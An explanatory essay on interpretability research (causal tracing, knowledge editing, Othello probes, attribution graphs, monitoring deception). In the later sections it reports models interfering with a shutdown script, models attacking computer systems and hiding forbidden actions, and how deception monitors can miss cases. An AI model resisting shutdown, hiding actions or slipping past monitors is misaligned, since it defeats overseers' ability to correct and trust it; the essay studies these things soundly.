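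The results were also similar when the researchers set activations to zero instead of restoring them, used GPT-2 XL or a different set of facts, or tested edits on paraphrases and related subjects. In fact forcing, fine-tuning uses the same noisy input as tracing. Tracing predicted the success of fine-tuning better in this case, so the noisy input accounts for some of the mismatch, but most of it remains unexplained.

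### Overriding a fact from another layer

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information from other layers: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

Suppose three layers add 1, 4 and 1 to the score for "Seattle" and nothing to the score for "Paris". Tracing would single out the middle layer. But an edit that adds 10 to the score for "Paris" would succeed in any of the three, because the total for "Seattle" is only 6. An edit to the last layer could also subtract 10 from the score for "Seattle" without changing the 4 that the middle layer adds. This may be why tracing didn't predict success at erasing facts either, since an edit can make an answer less probable without removing the fact from the model.

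Meng and colleagues' own conjecture leads to a similar conclusion. If any middle MLP can store any fact, edits should work throughout the middle layers, so a successful edit doesn't show which of those layers originally held the fact. Hase and colleagues still found this explanation puzzling, because later layers need the right information from earlier ones. The two papers cite the same 2021 study for opposite claims about whether swapping a transformer's layers does much harm.

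A recent example is consistent with overriding. In *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) used ROME to change Elon Musk's birthplace in GPT-2 XL from South Africa to Germany. Before the edit, the logit lens first showed a sign of the original answer at layer 39, where "Cape" was among the ten most likely tokens. After an edit at layer 17, "Germany" was already the most likely token at layer 24. If ROME had simply replaced the stored birthplace, the new answer should have emerged at about the same depth as the old one. The edit seems to work through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use, much as a swap can activate a dormant one.

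A successful edit is therefore poor evidence about location. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) studied Alpaca, which has 1,024 attention heads, and chose the 16 where probes could best tell true answers from false ones. Adding difference-of-means vectors at these heads made the model more truthful, while doing the same at 16 random heads had little effect. But when they trained the best possible edit for each set, the random heads often did just as well, and both sets matched training across all the heads. The first result is thus not strong evidence that the chosen heads control truthfulness. Editing a single head was sometimes enough. Of 24 heads picked at random, five were as effective as the full set, and none of the five had high probe accuracy.

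### One fact, several traced layers

Tracing may not even give a stable answer to the question of where a model recalls a fact. Benz and colleagues traced "Paris" in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, using three sentences about the Eiffel Tower:

| Sentence | Traced layer |
|---|---|
| "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" | 12 |
| "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of" | 16 |
| "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in" | 20 |

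Tracing three sentences about the Space Needle led to layer 18 for one and layer 14 for the other two. Someone who wants to edit what the model knows about the Eiffel Tower has to choose a layer, but the traces point to more than one.

These are a few hand-picked cases, and Benz and colleagues say that firm conclusions would need a deeper study. The last sentence also differs from the others in more than wording, since it could continue with "France" or "Europe". The traces for each fact fell in roughly the same region of the network, so tracing may reliably identify the region, even if not the layer.

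### Whether a better location would help

Tracing may have found the wrong components. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue that methods based only on the final output tend to find the components that extract a fact and put it into words, rather than those that look it up. They edited facts about athletes' sports in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. To find the lookup stage, they trained probes to read an athlete's sport and chose the MLPs in the layers where the probes' accuracy rose fastest.

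Edits to these lookup-stage MLPs carried over better to a new question format and were harder to reverse. On multiple-choice questions, which the researchers hadn't used for editing, the models gave the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than after edits elsewhere. The researchers also retrained the edited models on half of the original facts and tested them on the other half. This recovered up to 63% of the forgotten facts when causal tracing had chosen the components, but only about 20% when the edits were to the lookup-stage MLPs. The advantage was much smaller when the researchers changed the sport of every basketball player, for example to golf.

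So location can affect how thoroughly an edit replaces a fact, even if it hardly affects whether the answer changes. But even a correct location may not be the best place to edit. In *Storage Is Not Strategy*, Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) taught a model invented facts through chosen sets of weights, so they knew where the facts were stored. A localisation score identified the right weights with an AUROC of 98.1%. Yet choosing where to unlearn a fact by this score gave the better place for only 17 of 36 facts, which is about chance. Training a low-rank adapter, a small set of added weights, worked better for 35 of the 36.

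The best place also depends on how the edit works. Qian and colleagues chose equal numbers of weight groups for two similar unlearning objectives, and the two selections had only about a quarter of their groups in common. They propose scoring each group by the predicted effects of the planned update:

score = (*F* − max(*R*, *P*, 0)) / (|*N*| + ε)

Here *F* is the predicted forgetting, *R* and *P* are the predicted damage to two kinds of knowledge that should survive, *N* is the change on neutral text, and ε is a small constant. If *P* is 0 and *N* is 1 for two groups, one with *F* = 5 and *R* = 4 scores about 1, while one with *F* = 3 and *R* = 0.5 scores about 2.5. The second is the better place to edit, although changing the first would cause more forgetting. A method based on this score did better than existing ways of choosing weights in 19 of 20 comparisons, though sometimes by a small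 margin.

Training can also move the mechanism that a researcher has located. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, fine-tuned Mistral-7B on arithmetic while updating only the 800 weight matrices in its arithmetic circuit. This worked better than updating all the weights, but no better than updating 800 random matrices. Updating the circuit found after a full round of fine-tuning gave substantially better results. MLPs moved less than attention did, which may be why localisation looks more useful for editing facts than for training skills.

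Guo and colleagues' results support the view that researchers using tracing looked in the wrong place, but Qian and colleagues' experiment shows that this can't be the whole explanation. Hase and colleagues' own interpretation fits both results. They distinguish finding which activations carry a fact, which is the purpose of tracing, from finding which change to the weights would produce the best edit. Both may lead to the same part of the network, but researchers have to check whether they do.

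### What a localisation result licenses

A trace gives evidence most directly about the kind of intervention it used. If restoring an activation recovers "Seattle", a researcher can expect restoration at the same place to work on similar sentences with similar noise. The trace doesn't show what changing the weights will do, or that changes elsewhere will fail.

A trace can also narrow the search for a place to edit. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) studied models that fill in masked words in any order instead of writing from left to right. Tracing again pointed to early-to-middle MLPs at the subject's last token. The best layers for editing overlapped with the traced layers but did not match them exactly, so Park and Jo chose each model's layers by trying edits directly.

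Test edits can also show that a component with a strong trace is a poor place to edit. *Where Identity Lives* (2026) reports attempts to make an image-and-text model forget particular people. Updating the MLPs with the strongest traces gave the best combination of forgetting and retained knowledge. Attention had a strong trace too, but updating it caused hardly any forgetting.

The best reason to look for where a model stores something is to remove it permanently. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) trained models of 1 and 7 billion parameters on the personal details of invented people. They divided the people into groups and let the data on each group change only a chosen 5% of a pool containing most of the model's weights. Existing unlearning methods stopped the models from giving out the details but largely missed these weights, and attacks could bring the details back.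 When the researchers gave a simple unlearning method the correct weights, it erased the details thoroughly and withstood the attacks. They knew the correct weights only because they had chosen them before training. In an ordinary model, a trace alone is not enough to show that someone has found the correct weights. The claim needs further evidence, such as a failed attempt to recover the removed information by retraining.

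## Deciding how much detail is enough

Once a hypothesis has passed its tests, a researcher can stop or work out how the network computes the variable. The extra work can take months and doesn't always change the researcher's predictions. Two examples, Othello-playing networks and Claude's method of adding two-digit numbers, give some idea of what it adds.

### The board inside an Othello network

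In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on 20 million random games, written only as lists of moves. They gave it no rules or description of the board, but it learned to produce a legal next move 99.99% of the time.

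The researchers hypothesised that the network keeps track of the board. A non-linear probe read each square's state (empty, black or white) from the activations with an error rate of 1.7%. To test whether the network uses this information, they adjusted the activations until the probe read one square differently, then let the remaining layers run. If the hypothesis is right, the network should now predict the moves that are legal on the edited board. Across 1,000 test cases, its predictions averaged about 2.6 errors by this standard before the edit and about 0.1 after it. The edits worked even for boards that no legal game could produce.

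In a network trained to predict Othello moves, a linear probe for whether a disc was black or white got about a fifth of the squares wrong. In 2023, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found that a linear probe works well if it predicts whether a disc belongs to the player about to move. The network predicts moves for both sides in turn, so a black disc belongs to that player at one move and to the opponent at the next. A single direction for ownership therefore can't give the colour at every move. By using ownership instead of colour, the researchers could flip a disc in the network's representation of the board just by adding a vector to its activations.

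None of this explains how the network works out the board from the moves. According to *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), it combines many local rules rather than replaying the game one move at a time. One is roughly that if a player has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 now belong to that player. This rule is sometimes wrong because it ignores who owned those squares before, but it is right often enough to be useful, and other rules can outweigh it when it is wrong.

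The hypothesis about the board still predicts what happens when somebody edits a square, so the local rules don't refute it. But a collection of local rules may fail on an unusual position that few of them fit, whereas a program that replayed the game correctly would never lose track of a disc. A researcher can therefore edit the board without knowing the rules, but probably needs them to predict the network's mistakes.

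### How an attribution graph traces one answer

Language models are too large for anyone to find such rules one at a time by hand. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps that lead from one prompt to one output token. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, explain how to make one:

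1. Train a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns to imitate what the MLPs do. The one for Haiku had 30 million features.
2. Put the transcoder in place of the MLPs. The result is a replacement model, in which features do the work of neurons.
3. Run the prompt of interest. Wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real MLP's, add the difference back as an "error node". Keep the attention patterns from the original model's run.
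4. For each pair of connected features, multiply the activation of the earlier one by the strength of its connection to the later one. With attention held fixed, these contributions add up to the later feature's total input.
5. Remove the nodes and connections that have little influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained.
6. Sort the remaining features into groups with similar meanings, and test the resulting account by intervening on the original model.

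Suppose a feature for Texas receives 3 units of input from a feature for Dallas, 1 from a feature for "state" and 1 from an error node. The graph then explains 80% of the Texas feature's input. Nobody can interpret the error node, but including it shows how much of the input is unexplained.

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce the answer. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, but the features for naming a capital hardly changed. When they replaced the Texas features with the California features from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

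A researcher with the rough hypothesis that some variable represents the state would also have predicted "Sacramento". But the graph also contained a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas. Successful swaps wouldn't have revealed it, because the model's answer followed the swapped state anyway.

### Two paths to one sum

Haiku adds 36 and 59 in a way that people would be less likely to guess. One path in the graph estimates the size of the answer. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. Another path finds the last digit. A feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 activates features for sums that end in 5. The two paths meet near the output and together produce 95.

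The estimate only needs to narrow the sum to ten consecutive numbers, such as 88 to 97, because exactly one of them will end in 5. If it narrows the sum to 20 consecutive numbers, two candidates remain, and they differ by 10.

Haiku can't describe this method. When asked how it got the answer, it gives the standard school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, according to *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's summary of the two papers. Presumably it learned that explanation from text written by people but developed its own method of adding during training.

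The detail matters to anyone looking for variables in a model. Mueller and colleagues had searched other language models for a variable that holds the carried 1, with little success. If those models add as Haiku does, there may be no such variable, because an estimate and a last digit give the right answer without a separate carry. The graph also suggests that a model would make different mistakes from a person who carries. A person who forgets to carry a 1 gets a sum that is 10 too low, whereas a model with a poor estimate could be 10 too high or too low on any sum, even when there is nothing to carry.

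Some features for last digits also work outside arithmetic problems. Lindsey and colleagues found that the feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 was active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the next token was part of the year. The journal began in 1960, so volume 36 came out in 1959 + 36 = 1995. A researcher who had studied only prompts with a plus sign would have had no reason to expect this.

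### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimated that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from the successes, and even in these they found "only a small fraction of the mechanisms of the model". In their study of rhyming couplets, they found features for a planned rhyme in only about half of the poems. In the other poems, the model may not have planned the rhyme, or the transcoder may have had no features for the planned words.

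The replacement model is also a rough imitation. Ameisen and colleagues used an 18-layer model for testing, and their best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. They included only prompts on which the original was right but less than 80% confident, so easy cases didn't inflate the figure. Error nodes make the outputs match exactly on the prompt under study, but they don't guarantee that the replacement computes them in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to approximating a curve near one point. The tangent line to *x*² at *x* = 3 is exact there, but it gives 15 instead of 16 at *x* = 4 and 51 instead of 100 at *x* = 10.

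*What is the functional role of SAE errors* reports that error nodes often carry a substantial share of the causal influence, especially on complex, rare or out-of-distribution prompts, where people most want an explanation.

The graphs also show what information attention moves between tokens, but not why it moves that information. Ameisen and colleagues studied how a model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, the word "National" had almost no influence on the answer. They suspect that the word mainly affects where the model attends, which the method doesn't explain.

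Some of the checks are weaker than they look. To change a feature, the researchers fix its effects up to a chosen layer, so features before that layer must respond as the graph predicts. Lindsey and colleagues therefore consider changes to the model's final output the most important evidence.

In *WASD*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) made graphs for Gemma-2-2B and picked the 3, 5 or 10 nodes that contributed most to each answer. When they held these nodes at a multiple of their original activations and edited the prompt, the answer stayed the same in only 31% to 50% of tests. On film reviews, holding ten nodes worked worse than holding three. They also tried to make the model continue English prompts in Chinese, which worked 15% of the time when they held the top five nodes from Chinese prompts and 60% of the time when they used prompting.

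Yu and colleagues' own method kept the answer the same about 92% of the time, usually with one to three nodes. But it adds a node only if that raises this score, and it sets nodes to 6.5 times their highest recorded activation. A value that large may force an answer that the node doesn't normally determine. The test is also somewhat unfair to the graphs, because a graph describes how nodes contribute to one prompt with the rest of the network in its usual state. Still, the graphs' low scores show that a node's large contribution on one prompt is a poor guide to what it can control on others.

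### The case for partial understanding

Google DeepMind's interpretability team decided that pursuing more detail was no longer a promising approach. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues recommend choosing a proxy task, a measurable task on which success would be evidence of progress towards a larger goal. They argue that without one, researchers can easily fool themselves.

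Their main example is their own work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. They measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder reconstructed activations with a given number of features. The scores improved, but nobody could say how small the error had to be, or what an autoencoder with that error would be good for. They learned more from concrete tasks. They had predicted that probes built from a few autoencoder features would hold up better out of distribution than ordinary probes, but this was mostly false. Results on unlearning were also poor. The autoencoders were still useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

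Nanda and colleagues think the useful results of interpretability so far have come from very incomplete accounts of models. They don't rule out that full reverse-engineering could succeed with more time.

Sometimes a researcher doesn't need to look inside the network. In a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Nanda described an investigation of models that had interfered with a script that would have shut them down before they finished some maths problems. This looked like self-preservation, but a colleague read the models' written reasoning and hypothesised that they were confused about which instruction mattered more. When told that allowing the shutdown was more important than finishing the problems, the models stopped resisting. They complied even when told that they would be deleted and replaced. Obedience could explain part of this result, since the models were instructed to comply,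 but a strong drive to survive should have produced some resistance.

Anthropic's team gives somewhat different reasons for its change of direction. Lindsey writes that models have become better at solving problems without writing down their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 does this much better than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Reading a model's written reasoning was enough in the shutdown case, but it will reveal less if this continues. Anthropic also needs to find out what led to real incidents, such as models attacking other people's computer systems or trying to hide forbidden actions.

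The team still does basic research, but it now studies models at several levels of abstraction instead of always starting from the smallest components. We could describe the same bad decision in terms of the character a model is playing, its belief that it is being tested, or the neurons that were active. An investigator who wants to know whether a faulty instruction caused the decision probably doesn't need the neuron-level description.

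### The case for going further

Cammarata thinks researchers gave up on the details because they misjudged how hard the details were to work out. In studies from 2023, most neurons in language models seemed to respond to unrelated things. Counting positive and negative activations separately, Cammarata's preliminary estimates for Qwen3-32B are that about 90% of neurons have one main job, 7% have two related ones, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

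Many of the apparent mixtures make sense given how they developed during training. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself". Someone who looked only at the finished neuron might conclude that it had two unrelated jobs. Cammarata also retrained an old image-recognition network with a more modern architecture. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were interpretable, but 99–100% of the last-layer neurons in the new version were easy to interpret.

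Cammarata presents all this as a working hypothesis. The percentages depend on what counts as one job and how much weight weak activations get, and they may also depend on the text. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that interpretability is most valuable when a model does something unexpected, and asks whether the neurons remain as legible on gibberish, jailbreaks or patterns the model first encounters in the prompt. The post suggests testing whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt does.

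Shone and Dunlap tested neurons on practical tasks, choosing them by what activates them and what they add to the output. These neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using them to steer models worked about as well as trained methods did. Understanding individual neurons still wouldn't be enough to explain how a model combines them, since a single fact may involve many.

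Yogesh objects to how the pragmatic approach measures success. An interpretability method can improve our understanding of a model or improve a result such as deception detection, and these are different achievements. If researchers continue only the projects that beat simple baselines, they will drop work that produces understanding without an immediate use. Work on a model's internals is also slower than trying a new prompt, so it starts at a disadvantage.

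The addition case supports this objection. No practical task would have led anyone to study how Haiku adds 36 and 59, since a calculator does it better, but its method suggests why a search for the carried 1 might fail. On the other hand, DeepMind's team spent months improving reconstruction scores and learned what autoencoders were good for only from a few practical tests. It seems reasonable to let curiosity decide what to study but still require any resulting explanation to yield a prediction that could turn out false.

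Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, doubts the mechanistic approach altogether. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) quotes Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument that a terabyte-sized model may have no explanation short enough for people to understand. Results so far support this argument against full reverse-engineering, but it is much weaker against rough hypotheses, which leave out most of the model's detail. Hendrycks favours studying high-level representations spread across a network, and most steering vectors and probes in current use work with such representations.

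### Ruling out other causes

The best argument for wanting more detail concerns the claim that nothing else drives a behaviour. Suppose the output on an input *x* is

output(*x*) = *g*(*v*(*x*)) + *r*(*x*)

where *v* is the hypothesised variable, *g* is its effect, and *r* is the contribution of everything else. Real networks needn't split so neatly, but the formula is enough to show the problem. By changing *v* and watching the output, we learn about *g*. We learn nothing about *r*, which stays the same throughout. If *r* is zero on every input we try, it may still be large on one we haven't tried.

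Ablating everything except *v* tests *r* only on the inputs used in the test. If 3,000 random inputs produce no failure, we can be 95% confident that failures occur on fewer than about 1 in 1,000 inputs of that kind. For a model that handles ten million requests a day, this still allows up to 10,000 failures a day. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million inputs without a failure. The calculation also assumes that the test inputs resemble real ones, which may not be true if the model can distinguish the two.

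High average scores don't help much either, because a hidden mechanism that takes over on one request in 100,000 barely changes the average. An account could explain 99.9% of a model's behaviour and still leave that mechanism out. In the interview, Wiblin asked Nanda whether deception could be in the 10% of a model that researchers don't understand, or even in the last 1%. Nanda had just said that no field of safety should be expected to provide that kind of confidence, and that finding deceptive models with medium reliability would already be very helpful.

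Wiblin's question is a problem for detailed accounts as well as rough ones. An attribution graph with hundreds of nodes still has error nodes, and a single hidden cause is enough to undermine its explanation. More detail can uncover a particular rival cause, as it did with the shortcut from Dallas to Austin, but it doesn't gradually add up to a guarantee that no others remain. The researchers who reverse-engineered a modular addition network could rule out other causes because they could run all 12,769 possible inputs. Nobody can run every possible input through a language model, however well they understand its neurons.

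A more modest aim is to rule out particular alternative explanations, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends. The shutdown investigation worked roughly this way, since the two explanations, confusion and self-preservation, led to different predictions about the same prompts. A rough hypothesis is enough for this, but the method can't rule out an explanation that nobody has thought of.

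### Which safety claims need it

Many useful claims don't require ruling out other causes. Anthropic could say that recognising tests had improved Sonnet 4.5's results without knowing everything else that affected them. When researchers traced replies in Russian to faulty training data, correcting the data was worthwhile even if the data wasn't the only cause. A monitor's alarm about a transcript can also be useful without ruling out other causes, because somebody can read the transcript to check whether the alarm was justified.

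When the monitor flags nothing, we can conclude that the model is honest only if every route to deception passes through what the monitor measures. The introduction to Nanda's interview describes the hope of detecting 90% of the concepts a model is using 90% of the time. If that means an 81% chance of detecting any given concept, a monitor that met this target would still miss about one deception in five.

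Claims that a model has lost an ability have the same problem. Shone and Dunlap found that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide dangerous knowledge about hacking instead of removing it. Each method lowered the model's scores, so it had clearly changed something that affects the model's answers, but the knowledge could still be there and accessible in another way.

Nanda proposes combining several safeguards, each with its own gaps. If three monitors each miss 20% of deceptions and their failures are independent, only 0.8% (0.2³) of deceptions get past all three. But they may miss the same 20% if they all depend on the same direction in the activations. A developer can use rough causal hypotheses to find two safeguards that rely on the same variable, then replace one of them without having to show that the remaining monitors cover every possible cause.

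### Patterns without a tidy mechanism

Some people doubt rough hypotheses for the opposite reason. They might say that if the Othello network really uses many local rules, the board is only our way of summarising them. The philosopher Daniel Dennett answered a similar worry about beliefs and desires in his 1991 paper *Real Patterns*. He argued that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a full list of them, even if the description contains some errors.

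A string of 1,000 zeros and ones might alternate except for ten mistakes. Listing every digit takes 1,000 bits. Stating the rule takes a few bits, and locating each mistake takes about ten more, so the whole description needs little more than 100. The pattern is there whether or not any simple process produced it. If half the digits were mistakes, placed at random, stating the rule would save nothing and there would be no pattern.

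This standard also excludes some false hypotheses. Sutter and colleagues proved that almost any algorithm fits almost any network if the alignment map is unrestricted. But the map then has to contain most of the computation, so the description is no shorter than the network's workings. The Othello board does much better, because a description with 64 squares and a few rules of play predicts the effects of edits that would otherwise require tracking many local rules.

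Futrell and Mahowald similarly argue that complex behaviour such as language can have structure that people can describe. They are replying to Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could decide whether an image contains a pedestrian, somebody would have solved the problem long ago. Futrell and Mahowald regard the structures that linguists have identified, such as the grammatical relations between words, as real patterns that help to explain both brains and language models. Researchers using probes and interventions have found such structures in the models, as positions in a continuous space instead of explicit rules. The fit is approximate, because the models sometimes analyse sentences incorrectly and don't always generalise as people do.

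Linguists needed decades to find those patterns in grammar. Deception may not have equally good ones, since it may be a loose collection of behaviours with different causes. Researchers will have to check case by case whether a short description keeps predicting what happens when they intervene.

Even a real pattern has limits, and finding them may require a closer look. One of Dennett's examples is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by simple rules. A group of five cells called a glider reappears every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. Anyone who knows this can predict where it will be after 400 steps without calculating any cells, if nothing is in its way. If the glider runs into another group of cells, the prediction fails, and we have to calculate the individual cells to know what happens next.
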